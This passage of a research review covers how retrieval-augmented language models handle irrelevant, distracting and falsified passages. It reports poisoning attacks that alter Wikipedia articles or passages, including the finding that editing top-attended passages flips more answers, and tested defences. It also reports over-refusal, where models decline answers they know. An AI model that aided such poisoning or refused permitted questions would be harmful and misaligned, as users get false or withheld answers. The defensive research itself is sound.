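Two of the researchers behind *The Power of Noise*, Florin Cuconasu and Simone Filice, later helped to develop a measure of this harm. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a model a question $q$ and one irrelevant passage $p$. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model does anything else:

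$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - p_{\text{LM}}(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.9, the distracting effect is 0.1. Measuring this takes little compute because the model processes the prompt without writing a reply. However, the distracting effect is also high when the model ignores the instruction and answers correctly from parametric knowledge. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the measure mainly to compare passages for the same question, on the assumption that this tendency affects all of them about equally.

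They applied it to search results from Wikipedia, after removing every passage that contained or implied the correct answer. The irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were the most distracting. With a reranker, a second model that reorders the first 20 results, the irrelevant passages in the top five were even more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues argue that irrelevant passages the retriever ranks highly by mistake are also likely to mislead the model that reads them. A stronger retriever can still improve a system overall, because it also finds more passages that contain the answer.

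The researchers also looked for distractors that an ordinary search would miss. One method subtracts the vector of the correct answer $a$ from the question's vector before searching, which favours passages that are close to the question but far from the answer:

$$E_{\text{sub}}(q,a) = E_Q(q) - \lambda E_D(a)$$

Here $E_Q$ and $E_D$ are the encoders for questions and passages, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search avoids the answer. Another method had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of passage:

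- **Related topic:** for "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", the birth date of his son Robert.
- **Hypothetical:** an imagined or different situation in which the answer would be different.
- **Negation:** a wrong answer together with a statement that it is wrong.
- **Modal statement:** a wrong answer with a warning that it is uncertain.

Reranked search results supplied the most distracting passage, or tied for it, on 52% of questions. One question was which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the correct answer was *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor said that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer, although the prompt also contained a passage with the correct one.

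Amiraz and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts real errors by adding distractors to prompts that already contained a good passage. They called a passage weakly distracting if its score was below 0.2 and hard if it was above 0.8. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with the good passage alone, and how many percentage points it fell with each kind of distractor, averaged over both orders of the two passages.

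| Model | Good passage only | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

The good passage stayed in the prompt, so missing evidence cannot explain these results. Hard distractors lowered every model's score by at least 5.9 points, including that of the 70-billion-parameter model. Weak distractors barely lowered some models' scores, but raised none.

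Amiraz and colleagues argue that how distracting a passage is depends largely on the passage rather than the model. But the rank correlations between models ranged from 0.47 to 0.76, so models can still differ considerably on the same passage. One passage, about *Smokey and the Bandit II*, scored 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

### Ordinary search results

Researchers selected hard distractors to show what can go wrong. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) instead gave 11 models whatever an ordinary search returned. For each of 1,500 questions from Natural Questions and two other datasets, they retrieved between 5 and 100 Wikipedia documents, using either BM25 or a dense retriever. They tested the documents in the retriever's order, in reverse order and in random order. Another language model judged whether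 each answer was correct.

Let $f(q,k,o)$ be the score on question $q$ with $k$ documents in order $o$, and $f(q,0)$ the closed-book score. Cao and colleagues measured robustness in three ways:

- **No-degradation rate:** how often $f(q,k,o) \ge f(q,0)$, meaning that retrieval did not make the answer worse.
- **Retrieval size robustness:** how often the score with $k$ documents is at least as high as with every smaller number of documents tested.
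- **Retrieval order robustness:** the average of $1 - 2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score over the three orders.

All 11 models scored above 80% on each measure, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Cao and colleagues describe this robustness as surprisingly high. But the no-degradation rate counts every question that a model gets wrong without retrieval as a success, because the answer cannot get worse. A model that answers half the questions correctly without retrieval, and gets a quarter of those wrong with it, still has a no-degradation rate of 87.5%. This way of counting also puts larger models at a disadvantage because they have more correct answers to lose. Cao and colleagues give this as the reason some larger models had lower rates than smaller ones.

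Retrieval can lower a model's overall accuracy. Mistral-Large did better than o3-mini without retrieval, but with retrieved documents it did worse than both o3-mini and its own score without them. Retrieval made its answers worse on about 14% of the questions. Its accuracy with retrieval would have been about 12 points higher if it had kept the answers it got right without retrieval.

Most models became more accurate overall as the number of documents grew, although some answers still changed from right to wrong. But when Muthyam gave Flan-T5-base, a small older model, five passages instead of three, exact match fell from 48.1% to 36.7%, even though the share of questions for which the system retrieved the right source rose from 77.8% to 83.4%. The longer prompts came close to the model's 512-token limit, so some text may have been cut off.

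Cao and colleagues also tried two ways of prompting the models to use retrieval more carefully. In the first, the models answered without documents, then received their own drafts along with the documents. This made them more robust but limited how much they gained from retrieval. In the second, the models picked out the relevant documents and answered from those alone, which did not make them more robust. Cao and colleagues suspect that real search results are harder to sort than the artificial noise on which similar methods had worked.

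The reasoning model in the test, o3-mini, was about as robust and as accurate as GPT-4o, even though reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.

### Filtering for relevance

A separate component can also do the filtering. Yoran and colleagues used an entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another. Their system works in three steps:

1. The language model answers the question twice, once with the passage and once without.
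2. The entailment model, with 407 million parameters, estimates the probability that the passage supports the answer given with it. For questions with several steps, it also checks the intermediate answers.
3. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system keeps that answer. Otherwise it returns the closed-book one.

With random passages, the filter brought the scores on all five question sets back to within 0.2 points of the closed-book scores. With top results, it raised the StrategyQA score from 59.6 to 66.2. But it also rejected many useful passages. On 2WikiMQA, the top result had raised the score from 32.0 to 53.1, and the filter lowered it to 39.0, losing two-thirds of the gain.

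Yoran and colleagues examined cases in which retrieval led to a correct answer but the entailment model gave that answer a low probability. In about half of them, the passage did support the answer and the entailment model was wrong. In some of the others, the passage alone did not prove the answer, perhaps because the language model had combined the passage with knowledge stored in its parameters. An entailment filter rejects such answers even when it works as intended.

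Other filters shorten the retrieved text instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such extraction loses the answer. A small model was tested on questions from Natural Questions for which the retrieved passages contained the answer. The extracted text still contained it in 70.8% of cases, and in 75.2% when the model wrote out its reasoning about the passages before extracting.

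A loss of this size is hard to make up. Suppose a reader answers correctly 70% of the time when it gets the full passages and 10% of the time when the filter has removed the answer. If the filter keeps the answer in 75% of cases, the reader has to answer 90% of those cases correctly to match the 70% it gets with full passages, since 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70.

Zhao and colleagues then trained an extractor, EviOmni, with reinforcement learning. The rewards depended mainly on how closely the model's answers matched the correct one, including an answer written from the extracted text alone. The table shows exact-match scores for a model with 7 billion parameters, using DPR's top five passages. SEER is an earlier extractor that does not reason first.

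| Text in the prompt | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 47.3% | 18.0% |
| Full passages | 48.8% | 65.3% | 25.8% |
| SEER's extract | 45.0% | 64.2% | 25.8% |
| EviOmni's extract | 47.0% | 64.8% | 28.0% |

Extraction improved accuracy only on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one passage. On the other two sets, its benefit was shorter text, with EviOmni's extracts for Natural Questions about 18 times shorter than the passages. EviOmni's advantage over other filters may be greater when retrieval is worse. Zhao and colleagues tested a smaller version of it by adding up to eight random passages to the five retrieved ones. With all eight added, it still did better than another extractor, FilCo, did with no random passages.

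*ReFilter* filters inside the model. A separate encoder turns each retrieved token into a vector $c_j$, and a gate compares that vector with $h$, the language model's internal state:

$$\gamma_j = \sigma\big(w^\top [c_j; h] + a\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the model learns $w$ and $a$ during training. The system multiplies each token's vector by its gate value and by a learned weight for its position, then adds the vectors together. Unlike RETRO's attention weights, the gate values do not have to sum to 1, so they can all be close to 0. But the next step, layer normalization, rescales the summed vector to a standard size, so shrinking all the gate values by the same factor changes almost nothing. The gate can favour some tokens over others, but it cannot easily exclude the retrieved text altogether when none of it is useful.

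This matters for ComplexWebQuestions, a set of multi-step questions on which ordinary retrieval lowered the F1 score of all four models in the study.

| Model | Closed-book | Passages in the prompt | ReFilter, trained on this set | ReFilter, trained on general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.8 | 32.0 | 36.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.3 | 43.1 | 46.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.2 | 26.1 | 32.7 | 26.6 |
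| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.1 | 46.6 | 50.3 | 45.9 |

ReFilter beat the closed-book scores only after training on questions from the same set, and the closed-book models had no such training. When trained on general data, it scored below closed-book with every model. In a separate test, ReFilter lost less accuracy than other methods when medical text replaced a third or two-thirds of the retrieved passages. Medical text is easy to recognize as irrelevant to general questions, so this test was easier than one with passages on related topics.

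### Search agents

A search agent runs several searches and reasons about the results between them, so it can collect much more irrelevant text than a system that searches once. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch-Slice*, divide an agent's accuracy into two factors:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The first factor is the probability that the agent finds the evidence, and the second is the probability that it then uses the evidence correctly. The formula leaves out questions that a model answers from parametric knowledge alone, but it separates two problems that need different solutions. Lu and colleagues set the first factor to 1 by putting the evidence in the prompt, and accuracy still fell as they increased the proportion of distractors. They also describe a case in which GPT-5, a much newer reasoning model than o3-mini,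 retrieved the correct document and still gave a wrong answer, though a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

Their filter predicts where the useful stretches of text begin and end, and ordinary code then copies only those stretches. It raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on six question sets from 19.1% to 33.0% without changing the model. The filter was trained on two of the sets, but the average on the other four rose by about as much, from 20.7% to 33.6%.

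The gain may partly reflect a weak starting point, since a filter has much more room to help a system that does poorly with its full documents. Without the filter, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 13.4% on Natural Questions. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the same model scored 48.8% with five short passages and 25.0% with none. The two studies used different retrieved text and prompts, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

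### Training on irrelevant passages

Yoran and colleagues also tried leaving irrelevant text in and training the language model to ignore it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 1,000 examples from Natural Questions, pairing each question with a top result, a low-ranked result or a random passage with equal probability. The target was always the correct answer, so the model had to learn to use good passages and to rely on the knowledge in its parameters when the passage was useless. For 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA, they split 400 to 500 questions into about 1,500 single steps. Each training run took at most three and a half hours on one GPU.

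| Question set and passage at test time | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, top result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| Natural Questions, random | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA, top result | 64.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| 2WikiMQA, random | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA, top result | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| StrategyQA, random | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

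The model trained and tested without passages scored 34.1, 42.2 and 69.8 on the three sets. The model trained on the mix came within a point of these scores even when given random passages, so the passages did almost no harm. With top results, it scored 45.7 on Natural Questions, compared with at most 42.4 for Llama-2-70B, a model five times larger that had only worked examples in its prompt.

But much of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. When given random passages on Natural Questions, the original model scored 22.0 in the earlier table. Fine-tuning without any passages raised this to 31.1, and training on the mix added only 2.7 points more. Training on the mix made little difference compared with training on top results alone, except when the test passages were random, where the model trained on the mix scored 3.2 points higher on average.

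Amiraz and colleagues used harder passages. They fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages. The first training set used ordinary search results and the second used reranked results. In the third, half of the lists contained one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones the researchers could find, and the other half contained only distracting passages. The table shows accuracy on a mixture of all three kinds of list.

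| Model and test set | No fine-tuning | Search results | Reranked results | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Natural Questions | 37.9% | 40.7% | 39.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 35.9% | 40.1% | 39.1% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 67.8% | 67.6% | 64.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WebQuestions | 41.9% | 42.1% | 41.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 40.3% | 46.9% | 47.0% | 49.4% |
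| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 39.3% | 49.5% | 51.2% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 73.5% | 78.7% | 79.4% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WebQuestions | 40.6% | 48.0% | 48.6% | 51.0% |

The largest gain from training on hard distractors rather than ordinary search results was 7.6 points, for the smaller model on WebQuestions (the paper's abstract gives it as 7.5%). Most of the improvement came on lists with no relevant passage. On TriviaQA, the larger model's accuracy on those lists was 56.8% after training on search results and 68.9% after training on hard distractors. On lists with a relevant passage, the figures were 87.1% and 87.0%. On Natural Questions, training on hard distractors lowered the larger model's accuracy on lists with a relevant passage by 2.6 points.

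The difficulty of the distractors may not be the whole explanation, because half of the lists in the third training set had no relevant passage, while the other two sets contained whatever the search returned. FiD also became more selective when it was trained on poorer lists. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare easy and hard distractors while keeping the share of lists with no relevant passage the same.

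Neither study trained its models to decline to answer. Yoran and colleagues tried to avoid teaching their model to make things up by removing Natural Questions examples that GPT-3 could not answer closed-book. But their 13-billion-parameter model may not have known every answer that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did. When it didn't know the answer and the passage was irrelevant, training rewarded it for guessing. This kind of training therefore addresses the first half of the RARE criterion, keeping correct closed-book answers, but not the second, declining when the model has no good basis for an answer.

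### Over-reliance that looks like caution

A model can also rely on its passages so heavily that it refuses to answer a question it could answer without them. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) mainly studies the effects of falsified passages, but it also includes a control with three passages that were true but off-topic. Fasolino instructed a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information".

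| Text in the prompt | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Retrieved passages, unaltered | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Irrelevant passages | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The model declined to answer in all 147 runs with irrelevant passages, although it answered most of the same questions correctly without any. Ordinary retrieval caused the same problem less often. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but replied "Not enough information" when given the retrieved passages.

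The instructions explain much of this. In the closed-book test, Fasolino told the model to use its own knowledge, so the two conditions differed in more than the passages. The test also used only 37 distinct questions, mostly about well-known subjects. Whether refusal is a failure depends on what the system is for. If a law firm wants answers based only on its own files, a refusal is correct when the files don't contain the answer. A general assistant that refuses in the same way withholds something it could have told the user.

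The type of irrelevant passage probably matters too. Amiraz and colleagues gave a similar instruction to the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B, which often answered anyway when the passages were closely related to the question. A model can easily detect that the answer is missing when the passages are off-topic, so a test that uses only such passages can make it look more cautious than it would be with real search results. A test that counted only wrong answers would have recorded no failures in Fasolino's 147 runs.

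## False passages and conflicting evidence

A false passage usually does more harm than an irrelevant one because it supplies an answer to the question. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, using the same questions and three open-weight models. False passages about the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant passages usually changed it by at most 6. The false passages were written in eight styles, including rumour, satire and conspiracy theory, but style had little effect, changing the odds of an error by at most about a third.

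### Swapping the answer in a passage

Researchers often make false passages by entity substitution, a method from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. It works in three steps:

1. Take a question that the model answers correctly from a passage. For "Who did US fight in world war 1?", the passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, and the model answers "Germany".
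2. Replace every mention of the answer with another name of the same type, such as Taiwan.
3. Ask the question again. If the model answers "Taiwan", it has followed the passage. If it still answers "Germany", which no longer appears in the passage, it has used its parametric knowledge.

In this example the model still answered "Germany". Longpre and colleagues summarize many such tests with the memorization ratio,

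$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions that get the original answer and $p_s$ the share that get the substitute. A T5 reader trained with one passage per question gave the original answer 17% of the time on Natural Questions and the substitute 47% of the time, so its ratio was 17/64, or about 27%. The ratio leaves out the other 36%, when the model gave neither answer. For example, after an edit made a passage say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" (it means "The Crazy Chicken"), the model answered "the oiled bird".

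Longpre and colleagues wanted the model to follow the passage, so they counted "Germany" as a mistake, although it would be the right answer if the passage were a forgery.

Larger models relied more on what they had memorized. On questions similar to the training data, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% for a T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Reader models trained on poorly retrieved passages also had higher ratios. When a name absurdly replaced a date or number, the model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to the training data.

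Adding substituted passages to the training data almost eliminated the model's reliance on memory. On development questions whose answers also appeared in the training set, the ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, because the model had learned to take the answer from the passage instead of guessing a familiar name. The same training would presumably also make a model more likely to repeat a false answer from a planted passage.

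### When the passages disagree

Readers usually receive more than one passage. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the test on FiD and the original RAG model with up to 100 passages. They again kept only questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced the answer in every passage that mentioned it.

| Model and passages in training and testing | Training passages include the answer | Original answer | Substitute | Memorization ratio |
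|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, 1 passage | 48.5% | 10.1% | 61.1% | 14.1% |
| RAG, 5 passages | 62.5% | 11.6% | 63.7% | 15.3% |
| FiD, 5 passages | 72.9% | 2.7% | 53.1% | 4.8% |
| FiD, 100 passages | 88.7% | 2.4% | 64.5% | 3.6% |

FiD rarely gave memorized answers if its training passages had usually contained the answer. When it was trained with only one passage per question, the answer was missing about half the time, so training encouraged it more to answer from memory.

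The results changed when Chen and colleagues replaced the answer in only a random half of the passages that mentioned it. FiD then gave the original answer to 52% of Natural Questions items and the substitute to 25%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses its parametric knowledge to choose between conflicting passages. The model may also have preferred the original answer because a randomly chosen name can fit the surrounding text badly. The preference was weaker with more realistic substitutes, such as answers from an out-of-date copy of Wikipedia.

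FiD's answers depended on which passages supported them as well as how many. In Natural Questions, the answer appeared on average in about 17 of the 100 passages for a question. When Chen and colleagues kept it only in the passage that received the most attention and replaced it in the others, FiD still gave the original answer 41% of the time and the substitute 33%. When they left three passages intact, it gave the original answer 69% of the time. An attacker could exploit this tendency, since altering the top quarter of the passages changed about 30% of answers, compared with 8% for a random quarter.

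The model's confidence was a poor indicator of false passages. On Natural Questions, the probability it gave to the correct answer fell in about half the cases, whether a quarter or all of the passages were false. Chen and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to recognize when the system should decline to answer. It detected randomly substituted names almost perfectly but usually failed on conflicts caused by ambiguous questions, though training on several kinds of conflict helped.

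FiD's answers also depended little on verbs. Chen and colleagues edited every sentence containing the answer, changing "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East", for example, to say that the team did not win, might win or will win. FiD still gave the original answer 71% of the time with the negation and 84% to 87% of the time with the other edits. It seems to have picked a suitable name or date near the right words, regardless of what the sentence meant.

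### Altering whole Wikipedia articles

An attacker who edits Wikipedia changes articles rather than a random half of the passages about a fact. In *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022) simulated such an attack on FiD and Atlas. For each question, they chose between 1 and 100 of the articles that the 100 retrieved passages came from. They replaced the correct answer throughout those articles, using the method of Longpre and colleagues, and left the rest of Wikipedia unchanged.

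They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before the attack, so exact match starts at 100% by design.

| Question set and model | 1 article altered | 5 articles | 10 articles | 40 articles | 100 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Atlas | 69.4% | 35.9% | 24.3% | 9.7% | 7.8% |
| Natural Questions, FiD | 50.1% | 17.5% | 9.3% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA, Atlas | 91.6% | 66.9% | 53.6% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
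| TriviaQA, FiD | 87.0% | 61.7% | 49.4% | 20.2% | 13.8% |

FiD lost half of its initially correct answers on Natural Questions when one article was altered, and Atlas lost almost a third of its own. For example, a model that first answered 60% of all questions correctly and kept 69.4% of those answers would end up at about 42%.

Atlas's answers had changed to match its index when Izacard and colleagues replaced all of Wikipedia with a version from another year. The attack changed only a few articles and most of the corpus still supported the right answer, but the changed articles were among those the system read. One article can also supply several of the 100 retrieved passages. Scores level off at around 40 changed articles because by then the attack has altered nearly every retrieved passage that contained the answer.

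The attack did less damage on TriviaQA, where more of the retrieved passages contain the answer. If someone changes Barack Obama's birthplace in his own article, the article on his mother, Ann Dunham, may still give the correct one, so the reader has a chance of answering correctly. If only one article mentions a fact, no other article can contradict a false edit.

Some answers stayed correct even with 100 altered articles. Weller and colleagues examined 20 such answers from FiD on TriviaQA. For 13 of them, the correct answer was in none of the passages, so FiD must have learned it in training, as with the question of which country Dubrovnik is in. For the other seven, the substitution had missed another form of the answer. For a question about a dance craze, it replaced "The Charleston" and similar phrases but left "Charleston" unchanged.

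Several differences between Atlas and FiD could have contributed to the gap, so the results do not show that Atlas has a more robust architecture. Both use the same reader design, but FiD takes its passages from DPR, while Atlas uses a version of Contriever trained together with its reader. Weller and colleagues also used the XL version of Atlas, which has about 3 billion parameters, whereas the largest original FiD had 770 million. They tested the models on different sets of questions, because they selected the questions that each model had answered correctly.

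The simulated attacker alters articles the system already retrieves, which also gives it an advantage over an attacker who adds a new passage and must first get it retrieved.

### Asking the question in other words

Weller and colleagues proposed a defence that looks for unaltered passages elsewhere in the corpus. It has four steps:

1. The system answers the original question and counts how many of its 100 passages contain that answer. If more than five do, it keeps the answer.
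2. Otherwise, GPT-3 writes about ten differently worded questions with the same answer. For "In which year did Picasso die?", one of them asks how old he was when he died.
3. The system retrieves 100 passages for each new question and uses each set to answer the original question again.
4. It discards answers that appear in five or fewer of their passages and takes a majority vote among the rest.

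In one test, an altered article called the singer Van Morrison "Boutros Ghali Ivan", and the system gave "Boutros" as his first name. A search with a vaguer version of the question returned a passage about a book that described the early life of George Ivan Morrison, and the system answered "George". If a new search returned a passage from an altered article, the researchers supplied the altered text, so the defence could not work by retrieving a clean copy of the same article.

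| Question set and model | 1 article altered | 10 articles | 100 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Atlas | 78.1% (+8.7) | 37.7% (+13.4) | 17.5% (+9.7) |
| Natural Questions, FiD | 63.9% (+13.8) | 18.5% (+9.2) | 9.1% (+6.5) |
| TriviaQA, Atlas | 95.1% (+3.5) | 68.5% (+14.9) | 47.2% (+17.9) |
| TriviaQA, FiD | 90.8% (+3.8) | 62.8% (+13.4) | 33.2% (+19.4) |

Numbers in brackets are percentage-point gains over the undefended model. Deciding when to keep the first answer was important. With one altered article, a plain majority vote lowered Atlas's score on Natural Questions from 69.4% to 65.1%.

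With few altered articles, much of the gain did not depend on retrieving new passages. Using the reworded questions with the original 100 passages, Atlas scored 78.5% with one altered article, about the same as with new passages. With 100 altered articles, it scored 11.8% with the original passages and 17.5% with new ones.

The defence works only when a fact appears in several places. Most questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA are about well-known subjects. Weller and colleagues expect the method to be less effective for people and places that Wikipedia rarely mentions, but they did not test this. They argue that attackers prefer famous targets, but a company's internal documents may state many facts only once.

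The first check also counts passages without considering whether they come from independent sources, so a false name passes if one altered article supplies six passages containing it. The method also takes more computation, because each reworded question needs another search and another run of the reader. Even one reworded question improved results somewhat.

### Training a model to spot false passages

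Another approach is to judge the passages themselves. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, added a discriminator to FiD, a small classifier that estimates from the encoder's output whether each passage has been altered. They trained it together with the reader, using the loss

$$L = L_{\text{qa}} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p_{\text{disc}}(t_m \mid h^{d_m}) + L_{\text{contra}}$$

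The first term is the usual loss for answering the question. The second is small when the discriminator gives a high probability to the true label $t_m$ (altered or original) of each of the $M$ passages. Here $h^{d_m}$ is the encoder's output for passage $m$. The third compares altered and original passages so that the more numerous originals do not dominate training. The encoder learns from all three terms, so the vectors it passes to the decoder should indicate which passages are suspect.

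Hong and colleagues gave the models five passages per question and substituted entities in up to 35% of all passages. They also added the discriminator's predictions to the prompt of GPT-3.5, which had not been trained on altered passages. The table shows exact-match scores on Natural Questions.

| Model | None altered | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 63.3% | 47.7% | 40.0% | 30.6% |
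| FiD with discriminator | 63.2% | 51.8% | 45.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.2% | 45.0% | 37.8% | 24.2% |
| GPT-3.5 with FiD's discriminator | 56.3% | 49.2% | 41.6% | 28.6% |

Even with the discriminator's help, GPT-3.5 scored lower with retrieved passages at the highest level of alteration than the 36.8% it scored without any passages. Only passages that contain the answer can be altered, and these made up about 45% of a sample that Hong and colleagues inspected. Altering 35% of all passages, as the highest level does, therefore means falsifying about three-quarters of those with the answer.

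Substituting names leaves clues that a discriminator can learn. One edited passage names Patrick Denham as the founder of Victoria's Secret but still mentions "his wife Gaye Raymond". Hong and colleagues found such mismatches in 27.5% of the substituted passages, so they built a second test set, MacNoise, in which GPT-4 rewrote passages to support a wrong answer. With 35% of passages altered, GPT-3.5 scored 16.0% on a sample of MacNoise questions and 22.7% on the same questions when the altered passages had substituted names instead.

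On MacNoise, a discriminator trained on passages rewritten by GPT-3.5-turbo caught 63% to 69% of the altered passages, and 96% to 98% of the passages it flagged were altered. When Hong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to pick out the altered passages, it caught about half of them. With 35% of passages altered, 38% of those GPT-3.5 flagged were altered, which is barely better than flagging at random.

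But the discriminator may have learned to detect editing instead of falsehood. GPT rewrote all the altered passages in MacNoise, while the unaltered ones were ordinary Wikipedia text. To tell which the discriminator learned, researchers would need to include true passages that GPT had also rewritten. The discriminator also handled both substituted names and GPT's rewrites well only when it was trained on both, as one would expect if it relied on traces of each method. Honest mistakes and lies that a person wrote from scratch would contain neither kind of trace.

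### Noticing a conflict

A system could also tell the user that its sources disagree or do not contain an answer. *Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024) tested whether language models do this when instructed to. In the first test, none of the five retrieved passages contained the answer, and the correct response was "unanswerable". In the second, one added passage supported a different answer, and the correct response was "conflict". The third test used an ordinary prompt and measured whether the added passage changed a previously correct answer. The table gives results on Natural Questions.

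| Model | Recognized a missing answer | Gave a wrong answer instead | Recognized a conflict | Kept the correct answer | Switched to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.8% | 95.8% | 5.3% | 75.9% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.0% | 84.3% | 35.9% | 68.3% | 25.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 52.4% | 47.5% | 34.0% | 57.9% | 33.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 17.4% | 79.7% | 20.7% | 74.0% | 18.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 28.8% | 67.7% | 6.7% | 82.6% | 12.4% |
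| GPT-4o mini | 44.1% | 53.9% | 11.5% | 74.8% | 16.1% |

Gemma most often recognized that an answer was missing, partly because it replied "unanswerable" so readily, including to 28.6% of the questions whose answers were in the passages. Qwen1.5 72B kept the most correct answers in the third test but recognized few conflicts in the second. A model can apparently choose the right passage without being able to report that another one disagrees, in which case the user doesn't learn of the disagreement.

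Retrieved passages can disagree without any of them being false, so a single response of "conflict" would not suit every case. Park and Lee found passages saying that OPEC had 14 members in May 2017 and 15 in June 2018, both correct at the time. Others described a Scotch bonnet as a chili pepper and as a sea snail, and the name can mean either. The best response would give the latest figure for OPEC and both meanings for the Scotch bonnet. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), people labelled real Google results by the type of conflict they contained. The categories, which *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) also uses, include complementary information, differing opinions or research results, outdated information and misinformation.

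### Newer models and what their prompts tell them to trust

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 3,629 questions about news events. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a true passage and a false one for each question, and the models received one passage at a time. About half of the events happened before the models' training data ended. The rest happened afterwards, so the models could rarely have known the answers to those questions.

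Under the Baseline prompt, the model could use both the passage and its own knowledge, and give the answer it judged correct. Under the Verify prompt, it was told to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from the passage or decline. The table shows how often the models gave the false passage's answer.

| Model | Earlier events, Baseline | Earlier events, Verify | Later events, Baseline | Later events, Verify |
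|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% | 60.9% |

With the Baseline prompt, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini resisted most false passages about earlier events. They were much less likely to resist those about later events, where they had no stored answer to compare with the passage and where people most need retrieval.

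Telling the models to check the passage made them more likely to give a false passage's answer to questions about the earlier events. The increase was larger for questions that a model could answer without a passage. For GPT-5.1, it was 37 percentage points on those questions and 14 on the others. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages also fell, from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost always because it declined to answer. One question asked which caucus Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar had tried to form in April 2021. With the Baseline prompt, o4-mini correctly answered "America First Caucus" whichever passage it received. With the Verify prompt, it gave the false passage's answer, "Freedom First Caucus", and declined to answer when the passage was true.

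The problem with Verify was that it told the models to answer from the passage and gave them no option to use what they already knew. The instruction to check did not cause the problem. In a further test on 902 of the later questions, the models adopted more false answers with a prompt that put the passage first without asking for a check than they did with Baseline. Adding the check lowered that number for all five models in the comparison.

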